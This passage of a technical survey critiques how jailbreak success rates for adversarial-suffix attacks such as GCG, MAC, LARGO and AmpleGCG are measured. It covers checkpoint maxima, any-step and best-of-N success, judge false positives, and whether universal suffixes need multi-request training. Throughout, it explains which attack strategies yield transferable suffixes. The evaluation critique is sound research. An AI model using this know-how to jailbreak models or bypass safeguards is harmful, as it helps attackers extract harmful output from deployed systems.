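If the suffixes were fixed before the test, any-step success on a random sample of new requests is an unbiased estimate of the chance that at least one suffix works on another new request. Luck doesn't inflate it the way it inflates a maximum, but any-step success is much easier to achieve than success with a single suffix. Ten independent checkpoints, each with a true ASR of 5%, would have an expected maximum of about 9% on 100 requests, but an expected any-step success of 40%.

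### A published maximum over steps

Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, report a "Maximum ASR", the highest attack success rate on the test set at any step of the attack. Their attack, MAC, modifies GCG by building its shortlist of token swaps from a running average of the gradients from past steps, so that the shortlist depends less on the current request. To train a universal suffix, MAC updates the suffix on each training request in turn.

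They took 100 requests from AdvBench and divided them into five groups of 20. Each group served as the training set for one run, and they tested the suffixes from each run on all 100 requests. The "test set" therefore includes the 20 training requests. These are the averages over the five runs, with MAC at the setting that gave its highest average ASR:

| Model | Attack | Average ASR | Maximum ASR |
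|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 38.1% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | MAC | 48.6% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | GCG | 58.7% | 80.3% |
| Mistral-7B | MAC | 61.9% | 82.5% |

Zhang and Wei don't say which checkpoint they used for the average ASR. It could be the final suffix of each run or the mean over all its steps. On Vicuna, the maximum is about 35 points higher than the average for both attacks, so comparing one paper's maximum with another's average could suggest a large improvement where there was none.

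The training requests explain only a little of this gap. Even if the best checkpoint broke all 20 of them, it would have to break 82.6% of the other 80 to reach an overall ASR of 86.1%. For GCG, reaching 72.7% overall would require breaking at least 65.9% of the other 80.

Chance probably explains more of the difference, but not all of it. Each run makes 400 updates by going through its 20 training requests 20 times. The maximum over 400 independent checkpoints would exceed the true ASR by about 15 points at most, and correlation between checkpoints would reduce that. Some checkpoints must therefore have been much better than others, and reporting a poor one would have understated the attack. But the table doesn't show how much of the 86.1% would remain on fresh requests.

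The comparison between MAC and GCG is also less certain than the maxima suggest. MAC's figures come from the best of four settings, chosen on the same requests, though the other three also had higher maxima than GCG on Vicuna. Five runs are too few to be sure of a 13-point lead, because GCG's maximum had a standard deviation of 15 points between runs. The judge was a list of refusal phrases, which counted 42.5% of Mistral's replies as successes even without an attack.

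Zhang and Wei reuse the two Vicuna maxima as the baseline when testing defences. One defence, which filters out improbable text, reduced GCG's success rate from 72.7% to 28.0% and MAC's from 86.1% to 76.0%. A baseline picked for being high makes any defence look somewhat better than it is, because even a defence that only changed which requests the suffix worked on, without making the model safer, would remove some of the lucky successes.

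The same paper also reports the two kinds of maximum side by side. With separate suffixes for each request, GCG broke 75.0% of the 100 requests on Vicuna. Zhang and Wei give the average number of steps to a success, which suggests that they counted success at any step. The universal figure of 72.7% is close, but it is the ASR of one checkpoint from a run with up to 400 updates instead of 20.

### Choosing on the test set without calling it a maximum

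A reported ASR can be a maximum even if the paper doesn't describe it as one. The attack in *LARGO* optimises a continuous vector, then has the attacked model turn it into readable text, which becomes the suffix. It repeats this for up to 15 rounds. In the universal version, the algorithm tries each round's suffix on the test requests and stops if the ASR passes a threshold. If none does, it returns the suffix with the highest test ASR.

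The results come from 10 training requests and 200 test requests, and *LARGO* describes no third set. The reported ASR therefore appears to come from the same requests that decided when to stop and which suffix to keep:

| Model | GCG | LARGO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.5% | 22.0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Phi-3 (4B) | 8.0% | 20.0% |

Chance should inflate the maximum only modestly here, because there are few suffixes and many requests. If 15 independent suffixes each had a true ASR of 17%, their expected maximum on 200 requests would be nearly 22%. So the true figure for Llama-2-7B might be about 17%, still well above GCG's 9.5%.

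The larger doubt is how the GCG suffix was chosen. The two attacks had the same suffix length, batch size and number of training rounds, but *LARGO* doesn't specify which GCG checkpoint supplied the 9.5%. If it was the last one or the one with the lowest loss, the table compares the other attack's maximum with a single GCG checkpoint. In Zhang and Wei's experiment, GCG's best checkpoint had a far higher success rate than its average, so a 12-point difference could come from the choice of checkpoint.

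A large test set reduces the problem even with many candidates. Ben-Tov and colleagues give each of their 1,200 suffixes a "universality score", which is its ASR over 741 instructions. This is the quantity inside the maximum in $A_{\text{max}}$. If all 1,200 suffixes had the same true ASR, chance would raise the highest measured score by about six points at most. The spread they found, described earlier, was far wider, so most of it must reflect real differences between suffixes.

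Other papers avoid using the test set to choose which suffix to report. Huang and colleagues tested a baseline at steps they had fixed beforehand. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports results for universal suffixes on the 495 AdvBench requests not used for training, with each attack scored once per model and request. These designs may miss the best suffix of a run, but they don't select a suffix because it happened to do well on the test requests.

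### Choosing first and scoring once

The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on validation requests and score only that checkpoint on the test requests, using the three-way split described earlier. In the example with 500 equally good checkpoints, the top-scoring checkpoint would score about 65% on 100 validation requests and, on average, 50% on the test requests. If some checkpoints really are better, validation tends to find one of them, and its test ASR reflects its real advantage without the boost from luck in validation.

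An evaluator who has already tested every checkpoint on one set of requests can still make a similar correction. The evaluator splits the requests in half, picks the best checkpoint on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two scores. This needs no new replies if the evaluator saved the verdict for every checkpoint on every request. The best checkpoint may differ between the halves, so the average estimates how well this way of choosing works rather than the ASR of any one suffix. The evaluator also has to remove any training requests before splitting, because the split doesn't turn them into held-out requests.

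### AmpleGCG and the value of keeping every suffix

GCG discards thousands of suffixes during a run. Liao and Sun (2024) kept them in *AmpleGCG* and counted a request as broken if any suffix worked. They had noticed that low-loss suffixes sometimes failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat while others with a higher loss succeeded. In the failures, the loss was concentrated on the first token of the target opening, so the model began by refusing.

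They compared this with the usual practice of keeping only the lowest-loss suffix, on 30 requests from AdvBench. An attack counted as successful only if it passed both a check against a list of refusal phrases and a classifier. For the per-prompt attack, they kept every candidate that GCG sampled. For the universal attack, they trained on 25 other requests and kept only the lowest-loss suffix at each step.

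| Model | Attack | Lowest-loss suffix | Any kept suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Per-prompt | 20% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Universal | 23% | 83% |
| Vicuna-7B | Per-prompt | 93% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | Universal | 93% | 100% |

The 83% figure on Llama-2, up from 23%, is any-step success, which counts a request as broken if the suffix from any step worked on it. Each request could have been broken by a different suffix, so the figure doesn't show that a single universal suffix broke 83% of new requests. Because the requests were new, it is evidence that a *collection* of universal suffixes generalises well.

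In a second test with 100 other requests, the lowest-loss universal suffix broke 39% and a collection of 257 suffixes from the run broke 94%. On average, about 30 of the 257 worked on each broken request, which implies that a typical suffix broke only about 11% of the requests. The ASR for this run is therefore about 11%, 39% or 94%, depending on the measure. Liao and Sun don't report the ASR of the best single suffix. It must be between 39% and 94%, because the best suffix does at least as well as the lowest-loss one and no better than the whole collection.

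If every suffix had an independent 11% chance of success on each request, 257 suffixes would break practically all the requests. But none of them worked on six of the requests, so some requests must have been harder than others. This variation is why any-step success usually grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent.

In this second test, the per-prompt attack succeeded on only 1% of requests with the lowest-loss suffixes and 16% with about 192,000 candidates per request. But Liao and Sun had picked 56 of the 100 requests from those on which the per-prompt search had failed even with all its candidates, so comparing these rates with the universal suffixes' 94% is unfair to the per-prompt attack. The universal suffixes still broke at least 50 of those 56 requests, since the other 44 can account for at most 44 of the 94 successes.

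Liao and Sun then used successful suffixes to train AmpleGCG, a language model that writes new suffixes for any request. On the same 100 requests, its success rate was 83% with 50 suffixes per request, 93% with 100, 99% with 200 and 100% with 1,000. When both methods had 257 attempts per request, AmpleGCG reached 99% and the collection from GCG reached 94%. AutoDAN scored 40% in the same table, but it had only one prompt per request.

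### Ensembles, best-of-N and success@k

Several other measures fit the same scheme. The table shows what varies between attempts and when each measure counts a success:

| Measure | What varies | When it counts a success |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over steps | The checkpoint, but one for all requests | The chosen checkpoint breaks the request |
| Any-step success | The checkpoint, separately for each request | At least one checkpoint breaks the request |
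| Ensemble ASR | The suffix, from a fixed collection | At least one suffix breaks the request |
| Best-of-N | The suffix, wording or reply, over N attempts | At least one attempt breaks the request |
| success@k | The request, with one fixed suffix | The suffix breaks at least one of k requests |

Ensemble ASR and any-step success are both forms of best-of-N, where the attempts are the suffixes in an ensemble or the checkpoints of a run. An attacker can also join several suffixes into one string, but sending that string is a single attempt, so it has an ordinary ASR. When Zou and colleagues joined three suffixes, the ASR rose from 47.4% to 79.6% on GPT-3.5 but fell on GPT-4. Unlike an ensemble, a joined string can have a lower ASR than the best of its suffixes on the same requests.

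High best-of-N success doesn't show that any single attack is universal. The attack in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) makes random changes to a request until one version gets a harmful answer. Changes that worked on one request transferred poorly to others. In a test with spoken requests, the researchers searched for one combination of changes in pitch, speed and background noise that would work on many requests. The combinations they found raised the ASR on the requests used in the search but did not raise it significantly on unseen ones.

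Beyer, Scholten and colleagues describe the number of attempts with a list $(n_1, \ldots, n_T)$, where $n_t$ is the number of replies the attacker samples at step $t$. Standard GCG samples a single reply at the end, so its list is $(0, \ldots, 0, 1)$, while Best-of-N samples one at every step, which gives $(1, \ldots, 1)$. An attack succeeds on a request if any reply is harmful, so extra attempts can raise the measured success rate but never lower it. The researchers therefore compare attacks at the same compute budget, which covers both the search and the replies.

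Attacks with the same number of attempts can require different amounts of computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues calculate that, with the usual settings, generating the single final reply takes less than 0.01% of the computation in a GCG run. After running the search, an attacker can therefore sample many more replies with almost no extra computation.

In the comparison described earlier, GCG had one reply and the other attack had 392. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest counting GCG's success over 392 of its 500 checkpoints instead. They also recommend a baseline that resamples replies to the original request without any attack. With 50 replies per request at a temperature of 2.0, this baseline succeeded on 83% of 160 requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on that model, and most of the others scored less than 60%. The judges were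 different, and some of the requests were barely harmful, but the comparison shows how much of a best-of-N success rate can come from the number of attempts.

### One suffix tried on k requests

The measure success@k asks how likely a fixed suffix is to succeed at least once when an attacker uses it on $k$ different requests. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* defines it as

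$$\text{success@}k = 1 - (1 - \mathrm{ASR})^k$$

The suffix from Checkpoint-GCG had an ASR of 75.3% on 198 held-out samples against a Llama-3 model with a defence against prompt injection. With five samples, the formula gives 99.9%. A suffix with an ASR of 10% would reach 41% with five samples and 88% with twenty.

The formula adds no information to the ASR, but it is useful for assessing prompt injection, where an attacker who hides the same text in many documents may need only one of them to work. An attacker who wants an answer to one particular request, however, gains nothing from a success on another.

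It also assumes that the $k$ samples are independent. This is reasonable if they are drawn at random from the population the ASR describes, but less so if they all come from one user with similar tasks, because the suffix may then work on all of them or none.

An evaluator shouldn't use this formula for repeated attempts at the *same* request. Suppose a suffix always works on half of the requests and never on the other half, as can happen when the model always picks its most probable token. Its ASR is 50%, and five attempts at each request still succeed on only 50% of the requests, but the formula would give 97%.

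### False positives over many attempts

The judge's mistakes matter more as the number of attempts grows, because one false positive is enough to count a request as broken. Suppose an attack never succeeds, but the judge wrongly marks 10% of the replies as successes. If the mistakes were independent, the reported success rate would be 10% with one attempt, 65% with ten and 99.5% with fifty. Mistakes on replies to the same request are probably correlated, which would lower the last two figures.

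*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case in which best-of-N had the highest ASR of the attacks compared, but the lowest after each ASR was multiplied by the judge's precision to correct for false positives. This correction may be too harsh on best-of-N if the precision refers to single replies, because the judge can mark several replies to a request as harmful, and only one of them has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. But a single marked reply gave very little confidence that a best-of-N attack had succeeded, so the correction is probably in the right direction.

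The maximum over steps has a milder form of the same problem. Choosing the checkpoint with the most apparent successes favours checkpoints whose replies the judge happens to wrongly mark as successes. Human labels on a sample of replies from the chosen checkpoint, rather than from the whole run, would reveal this.

### When a maximum is the right measure

Zhang and Wei justify their maximum by pointing out that an attacker wants one effective suffix and can use the suffix from any step. This is a good reason for a developer to look at the maximum too, since it shows whether a run found any suffix that works on more than, say, 30% of a fixed list of requests. The final-step ASR could miss a serious weakness if the run happened to end on a weak suffix.

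The argument is weaker when the maximum is used to predict what an attacker will achieve. The attacker has all the suffixes, but the evaluator picks the best one using the test results. An attacker with the model's weights can try the suffixes on other requests and choose a good one, whose true ASR should be close to the best. For an attacker who can't query the target model beforehand, the maximum is too high an estimate.

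Any-step success is an appropriate measure when an attacker can send many suffixes for one request and recognise a useful answer. It overstates the attacker's success if the service limits the number of attempts or blocks accounts after repeated refusals.

A low maximum doesn't prove that a model is robust, because it covers only the suffixes from the evaluator's runs. A different starting string or more steps might produce a more successful suffix. The maximum can therefore understate what the best possible suffix could do, even if it overstates how well the chosen suffix works on new requests.

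### What to report

Readers need the following information to interpret a maximum or compare it with another result:

- The formula, including whether one suffix had to serve for all the requests or each request could have its own.
- The set of requests behind the number, and whether any of them played a part in the optimisation or in choosing the suffix.
- The number of checkpoints, suffixes and replies per request over which the evaluator took the maximum.
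- The rule for choosing the suffix, the number of runs and settings tried, and the spread between runs.
- The final-step ASR on the same requests, and the ASR without a suffix for the same number of replies.
- The judge and its error rates, preferably measured on replies from the chosen suffix.

Publishing the verdict for every checkpoint and request would let readers calculate all four summaries. One sentence in the text can cover most of the list, for example: "We trained one suffix on 25 requests and chose it from 20 checkpoints by its ASR on 25 validation requests. It succeeded on 41 of 100 test requests, with one reply per request."

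## Testing whether a universal suffix needs training on many requests

Training a suffix on 25 requests takes up to 25 times the computation of training it on one. Zou and colleagues describe optimising over several requests as important for a reliable suffix, and most later universal attacks do the same. Two studies from 2025 question whether using several requests is necessary. Both found that a suffix trained on a single request can work on many others, although most such suffixes don't.

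### The case for training on many requests

Zou and colleagues compared separate suffixes with a shared one on two models, using both GCG and the older AutoPrompt search:

| Model | Search | Separate suffixes, each on its own request (100) | Shared suffix, training requests (25) | Shared suffix, new requests (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GCG | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| Vicuna-7B | AutoPrompt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
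| Llama-2-7B-Chat | GCG | 56% | 88% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | AutoPrompt | 45% | 36% | 35% |

The case for training on many requests rests on GCG's results for Llama-2, because every method in the table scores above 90% on Vicuna, which leaves little room for a difference. On Llama-2, a shared suffix tested on requests it wasn't trained on scored 28 percentage points higher than separate suffixes, each trained on the one request it was tested on. If both sets of requests were random samples, the 95% interval for that gap would be about 15 to 39 points, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the separate suffixes were tested on the first 100 requests in AdvBench and the shared suffix on others, which may have been easier.

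With AutoPrompt, the separate suffixes do better instead, by about ten points. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but it is no evidence that sharing a suffix helps every search method.

The later comparisons are also mixed. In Biswas and colleagues' experiments, the shared suffix did worse on four of five models, and in Zhang and Wei's it did about as well on Vicuna. The 28-point gap is therefore the best result for the shared suffix rather than a typical one.

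The experiment also doesn't show whether training on 25 requests makes a suffix more universal, because Zou and colleagues tested each single-request suffix only on the request it was trained on. They would have needed to test those suffixes on other requests too.

### Why a shared suffix could beat tailored ones

It seems odd that a suffix made for one request would do worse on it than a suffix made for others. If the shared suffix breaks a request, a working suffix for that request exists, and a per-prompt search could in principle have found it. The tailored suffixes must have done worse because their searches failed to find suffixes that worked.

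One possible reason is that the shared suffix used much more computation. Both kinds of suffix were trained for 500 steps, but the shared suffix was trained on up to 25 requests and each tailored suffix on only one.

The search may also get stuck. GCG changes one token at a time, so it can reach a suffix that no single swap improves much, even though better suffixes exist. Adding a request changes the loss, so a swap that didn't help with the first request alone may now lower it. Training on several requests could therefore help the search get unstuck, whether or not fitting more requests makes the suffix more general.

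Because the loss is only a proxy, a tailored suffix can lower it without getting the model to answer. A suffix that has to produce 25 different openings has fewer ways to lower the loss without weakening refusals in general.

Luck is a simpler explanation for the difference between 84% and 56%. The 84% comes from one suffix, and GCG's results vary a lot between runs, while the 56% is an average over 100 separate runs.

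### Fifty suffixes, each trained on one request

Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, ran the missing comparison. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who studied goal hijacking.) They used GCG to train one suffix on each of 50 AdvBench requests, then tried every suffix on all 50 requests, which gave 2,500 results per model.

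Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if the suffix trained on request $j$ succeeds on request $i$, and 0 otherwise. With $N = 50$, the grid gives three different success rates:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{ii} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{ij} \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unv}} = \max_{j}\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_{ij}$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{ind}}$ is the usual per-prompt rate, where each suffix is tested only on its own request. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}$ is the rate for an attacker who picks one of the 50 suffixes at random and uses it on every request. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{unv}}$ is the rate of the best single suffix.

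A grid of four requests shows how the three can differ:

| Suffix trained on | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | yes | – | – | – | 25% |
| Request 2 | yes | – | yes | yes | 75% |
| Request 3 | – | – | – | – | 0% |
| Request 4 | yes | – | yes | – | 50% |

Only the suffix for request 1 breaks its own request, so the per-prompt rate is 25%. Six of the 16 cells are successes, so the average rate is 37.5%. The best suffix breaks three of the four requests but fails on the one it was trained on.

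Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern on all five models they attacked:

| Model | Per-prompt rate | Best single-request suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 34% | 88% |
| Llama-3 | 2% | 18% |
| Mistral, version 0.1 | 22% | 82% |
| Mistral, version 0.2 | 20% | 92% |
| Vicuna, version 1.5 | 54% | 80% |

The source and target model are the same in each row, so these results don't measure transfer between models. The Llama-2 per-prompt rate is lower than the 56% in Zou and colleagues' experiment, probably in part because Huang and colleagues kept a system prompt with instructions to be safe. They also used a different judge, Llama Guard 2.

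The size of these gaps is uncertain. Another table in the same paper gives the per-prompt rate as 54% instead of 34% on Llama-2, and 92% instead of 22% on the older Mistral model. The paper does not explain the difference. The best suffix is also ahead on all five models in that table, but by only four and eight points on the Mistral models.

Huang and colleagues also say that the *average* suffix beats the per-prompt rate. This is a stronger and more surprising claim, because it means that an attacker with one target request would do better to train on a different request. They show these averages only in a chart, and the evidence for the best suffix is clearer.

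The effect is less clear for other attacks. With a gradient-based method that produces readable suffixes, the success rate on Vicuna rose from 6% to 18%. With the genetic algorithm AutoDAN, the success rate on Llama-2 stayed at zero even for the best suffix.

An earlier workshop version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (2024), reports the same main result, with identical figures for the two Llama models.

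### From the selection set to unseen requests

Huang and colleagues tested 50 suffixes and reported the highest success rate, 88%, on the same requests they used to pick the best suffix, so some of that 88% must be luck. Those requests also include the one the suffix was trained on.

The earlier formula for equally good, independent suffixes gives an upper limit on the effect of luck. If every suffix had a true success rate of about 74%, the best of 50 would be expected to score 88% on 50 requests. With a true rate of about 9%, the expected best score would be 18%.

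The conclusion clearly holds for Llama-2, because 74% is still far above 34%. It is less certain for Llama-3, where the per-prompt rate is one success in 50. The interval for that rate is 0.4% to 10.5%, so a true rate of 9% for both kinds of suffix would fit the data.

The Llama-2 suffix also succeeded on 80% of 50 harmful requests from another dataset, which were not used in training or selection (interval 67% to 89%). That is four fewer successes than a rate of 88% would give, and it is good evidence that a suffix trained on one request can be universal.

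It is also the only such test by Huang and colleagues in which the suffix attacked the model it was trained on. The same table has results for four other models, but these results don't match the paper's main table, and some column labels may be in the wrong order. For the other four models in the comparison above, the only results for suffixes trained and tested on the same model are from the selection set.

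The paper's better-known tests use 50 unseen AdvBench requests on commercial models, so they measure the effect of new requests and transfer to new models together. In these tests, the best GCG suffix from Llama-3 succeeded on 20% of requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo and 2% of those to GPT-4o. Most of the high success rates in the paper's abstract come from a modified attack that directly targets the model's refusal mechanism.

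### Why the tailored suffixes lost

Huang and colleagues offer three explanations, which are compatible with each other.

First, GCG's suffixes are far from optimal and vary a great deal. Repeating the search on the same training request with ten random seeds produced suffixes with very different success rates on the whole set. Choosing the best of many runs takes advantage of this variation.

They add that the best shared suffix could not mathematically beat the tailored ones if each tailored search had found the true optimum. This is slightly too strong, because the search minimises the loss, not the number of refusals, and the suffix with the lowest possible loss on a request could still fail to get an answer. In the workshop version, they make the safer claim that the shared suffix would be extremely unlikely to win in that case.

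The second explanation is that some requests are better to train on than others. Huang and colleagues picked the five requests that had produced the best suffixes in one run on Llama-2 and the five that had produced the worst. Over ten runs, suffixes trained on the first five had significantly higher success rates. But the request that gives the best suffix changes from seed to seed, so an attacker can't know in advance which one to use.

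The third explanation, which appears only in the final version, is that the loss is hard to optimise. For some requests, the target opening may be so unnatural that the search settles on a poor suffix, while an easier request makes the same weakness in the model easier to find. As evidence, the paper reports that changing the loss and the target together raised the per-prompt rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 58%.

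The results on Llama-3 also fit this idea. The best suffix that failed on its own training request succeeded on 18% of the set, compared with 6% for the best suffix that succeeded on its own request. An attacker who discarded every suffix that failed on its own request would therefore have lost the best one. The opposite held on Llama-2, where the best suffix that succeeded on its own request reached 88%, compared with 44% for the best that didn't.

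### Selection also uses many requests

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong universal attacks don't require optimisation across many requests. They are right about the optimisation, but their procedure still needed 50 requests to find out which of the 50 suffixes worked best.

Training and selection use the requests differently. In multi-prompt training, the requests enter the loss at every step and influence every token. In selection, each suffix is finished before the other requests are tried, and they affect only the choice between finished suffixes:

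$$s_{\text{train}} \approx \arg\min_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathcal{L}_j(s) \qquad\qquad s_{\text{select}} = \arg\max_{s \in \{s_1,\dots,s_K\}}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} c\big(f(r_j \oplus s),\, r_j\big)$$

Here $s_1$ to $s_K$ are the single-request suffixes, and the other symbols are as before.

Selection has two advantages. It counts actual answers instead of relying on the loss, and it has less opportunity to overfit because it makes only one choice, among 50 suffixes, while a GCG run makes 500 choices in a row, each from about 500 candidates. But selection can't improve a suffix, so if none of the $K$ suffixes is universal, using more selection requests will only confirm that.

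So the question in this section's title splits into separate questions with different answers.

*Can a suffix be universal without training on many requests?* Yes, and the 80% on unseen requests to Llama-2 is enough to show it.

The evidence suggests that an attacker can't reliably get a universal suffix by training on a single request without trying the suffix on others. A typical suffix trained on one request is much weaker than the best one, and its success on that request doesn't reliably predict its success on others.

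An attacker or evaluator has to decide whether to spend a given amount of computation on training with many requests or on many short trainings followed by selection. Huang and colleagues don't show which is better, because they didn't train a multi-request suffix for comparison.

The closest comparison for Llama-2 is between Zou and colleagues' suffix, which succeeded on 84% of new requests after the equivalent of at most 25 single-request runs, and Huang and colleagues' best suffix, which succeeded on 80% after 50 runs. These figures suggest that training on many requests gives about the same result with half the computation or less. But the judges, test requests and system prompts differed, and the two intervals overlap almost completely, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

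### How many single-request runs it takes

How well selection works depends on how common good suffixes are. If a share $q$ of single-request runs produces a universal suffix, and the runs are independent, then the chance of getting at least one in $K$ runs is $1-(1-q)^K$. Huang and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of their suffixes were universal and transferable. For shares in that range, the formula gives:

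| Share of runs that give a good suffix | 10 runs | 25 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 40% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 72% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 93% | 99% |

A study with 50 runs per model will therefore usually find a strong suffix, while a study with ten may well miss it, even if both use the same kind of suffix. Testing the finished suffixes adds little computation. If one reply takes less than 0.01% of the computation in a GCG run, as estimated earlier, testing ten suffixes on 50 requests takes less than 5% of one run.

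### Ten single-request runs against one ten-request run

For each of three models, Ben-Tov and colleagues picked ten harmful instructions at random, trained a separate suffix on each, and trained one more suffix on all ten together. Both approaches used the same amount of computation, about that of ten ordinary GCG runs. They scored the suffixes on instructions that neither approach had trained on, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds.

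| Model | Average single-request suffix | Single-request suffixes that beat the ten-request suffix | Seeds in which at least one of ten beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.2% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.1% | 37.5% | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.1% | 33.6% | 3 of 3 |

The two right-hand columns measure different things. If training on ten requests made a suffix no better than training on one, single-request suffixes would beat ten-request suffixes about half the time. The observed shares are below half on all three models, so the ten-request suffixes seem to be better than a *typical* single-request suffix. With only three ten-request suffixes per model, this is clear for Gemma and only suggestive for the other two.

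The best of ten single-request suffixes is a much stronger baseline. If all the suffixes came from the same distribution, it would beat the ten-request suffix 10 times in 11. It won only five of the nine comparisons. Training on many requests therefore helped overall, but not enough to make it the better use of computation on every model.

On Gemma, none of the 30 single-request suffixes beat the ten-request suffix from the same seed. On Qwen, one of the ten single-request suffixes from each seed did, and even an average single-request suffix worked on a third of the instructions.

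The Llama result is weaker support for selection than it looks. The single-request suffixes had an average success rate of only 2.1%, yet more than a third of them beat the ten-request suffix. This is only possible if the ten-request suffix had a success rate below 10% in at least one seed. Both methods probably failed there, with only a slight difference between them.

The design favours the single-request suffixes because Ben-Tov and colleagues count a win if any of the ten scores higher than the ten-request suffix on the evaluation instructions. A real attacker would have to choose among the ten using other requests, and would sometimes choose wrong. The design may also put the ten-request suffix at a disadvantage because its training used all ten instructions from the start, and Zou and colleagues had found that adding requests gradually works better.

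The published percentages are also hard to interpret exactly, because ten suffixes and three seeds give 30 suffixes per model, and neither 37.5% nor 33.6% of 30 is a whole number.

Changing the loss made a bigger difference than either choice on two of the models. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to the loss that strengthens the suffix's influence on the chat-template tokens just before the reply, and still trained on one request at a time. The average success rate rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma, from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama and from 35.1% to 38.6% on Qwen. At least one of these suffixes beat the ordinary ten-request suffix in two of the three seeds on Gemma and in all three on Llama and Qwen. Only 6% of the Gemma suffixes did, so selection still mattered there.

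The single-request suffixes from AnchorRep, described earlier, varied just as widely, working far more often on Mistral-7B than on Llama-3-8B or Vicuna-7B.

### A shared suffix against tailored ones on a decision model

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) found a similar advantage for shared suffixes on a very different kind of system. Its target, Jev, is a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers fixed questions about a document. The developer writes a question, such as whether a news story is about sport, and Jev returns a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text.

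The attacker can add up to 32 tokens to the end of the document to try to turn a correct "yes" into a "no". The added text must not mention the subject of the question, so that the correct answer stays the same. Without access to the model's weights, Liu and colleagues used an evolutionary search, which makes small random changes to the best suffixes so far and keeps those that raise the probability of "no".

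They ran the search in two ways on nine public datasets. One looked for a separate suffix for each document. The other looked for one suffix that raised the average probability over ten training documents, which they then tried on documents the search had not used:

| | Documents flipped | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate suffix for each document | 58 of 180 | 32% | 26% to 40% |
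| One suffix per dataset, on unseen documents | 114 of 264 | 43% | 37% to 49% |

A neutral note added to the same unseen documents flipped none of them.

The shared suffix did better overall, but it led on only four of the nine datasets. On one of those four, a set of encyclopedia entries, it flipped 63% of documents, compared with 5% for the separate suffixes. On a news dataset, it flipped 10%, compared with 30%. The intervals in the table treat every document as independent, but all the documents in a dataset share one suffix, so the second row depends on only nine suffixes. The 11-point lead could easily disappear with nine other datasets.

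The query budgets were also unequal. Each shared search could use up to 50,000 queries, testing 5,000 candidates on ten documents apiece. Each separate search had 2,000 queries, and its success rate was still rising when the queries ran out. A longer separate search might have closed the gap.

Unlike a chat model, Jev has no refusals to overcome, and the search has no target opening. The search raises the same probability that decides whether the attack succeeds, so a suffix can't score well and then fail because a refusal comes later in the reply. The result therefore can't show how multi-prompt training affects refusals.

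It does suggest that tailored suffixes can do worse for reasons other than a mismatch between loss and success. A search on a single document may get too little information. If Jev gives its answer a probability close to 1, most small changes to the suffix barely affect that probability, so the search can't identify which changes helped. Among ten documents, a few are likely to have less extreme probabilities, which can reveal the helpful changes. This explanation is a guess, but it would also fit chat models that refuse some requests much more firmly than others.

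Liu and colleagues didn't try the single-document suffixes on other documents, so their experiment can't show whether the best of 20 such suffixes would have matched the shared one. The experiment by Zou and colleagues has the same gap.

They did try each shared suffix on the other datasets, which use different questions. On average, a suffix flipped 18% of the documents in those datasets. One suffix, trained on long scientific papers, flipped 50% of unseen papers from its own dataset but 90% to 100% of the documents in five others. As with the single-request suffixes on Llama-3, what a suffix was trained on was a poor predictor of where it worked best.

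### Results on newer open models

Most of the evidence on chat models comes from Llama-2 and other models from 2023 and 2024. *Sockpuppetting* includes GCG baselines on the somewhat newer Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. It follows the original design, with a separate suffix for each of the first 100 AdvBench requests, and one suffix trained on 25 requests and tested on the next 100.

The paper reports that the shared suffixes generally did better than the separate ones and suggests that a separate suffix may overfit its prompt. But each separate suffix was tested on the prompt it was trained on, so overfitting that prompt should help. A more plausible explanation is that the suffix overfits the *target opening*, making that opening likely without making the model comply.

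For Gemma and Llama, two of the three models, GCG's success rate was close to the rate with no attack, whether the suffixes were separate or shared. The gaps the paper reports between GCG and its other attacks imply that on Llama-3.1-8B the shared suffix succeeded on about 7% of requests and the separate ones on at least 8%. Any advantage for the shared suffix must therefore come mainly from Qwen.

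These low rates may reflect the implementation as much as the models. The suffixes had ten tokens instead of the usual 20, the search stopped early if it made no progress, and the shared suffix was trained on all 25 requests from the start. The paper warns that its GCG results are at the low end of the published range.

It illustrates that range with five published figures for GCG on Llama-2, from 23.7% to 88%. But the 88% is the training ASR of Zou and colleagues' shared suffix, and their per-prompt rate was 56%, so part of the range comes from comparing different measures.

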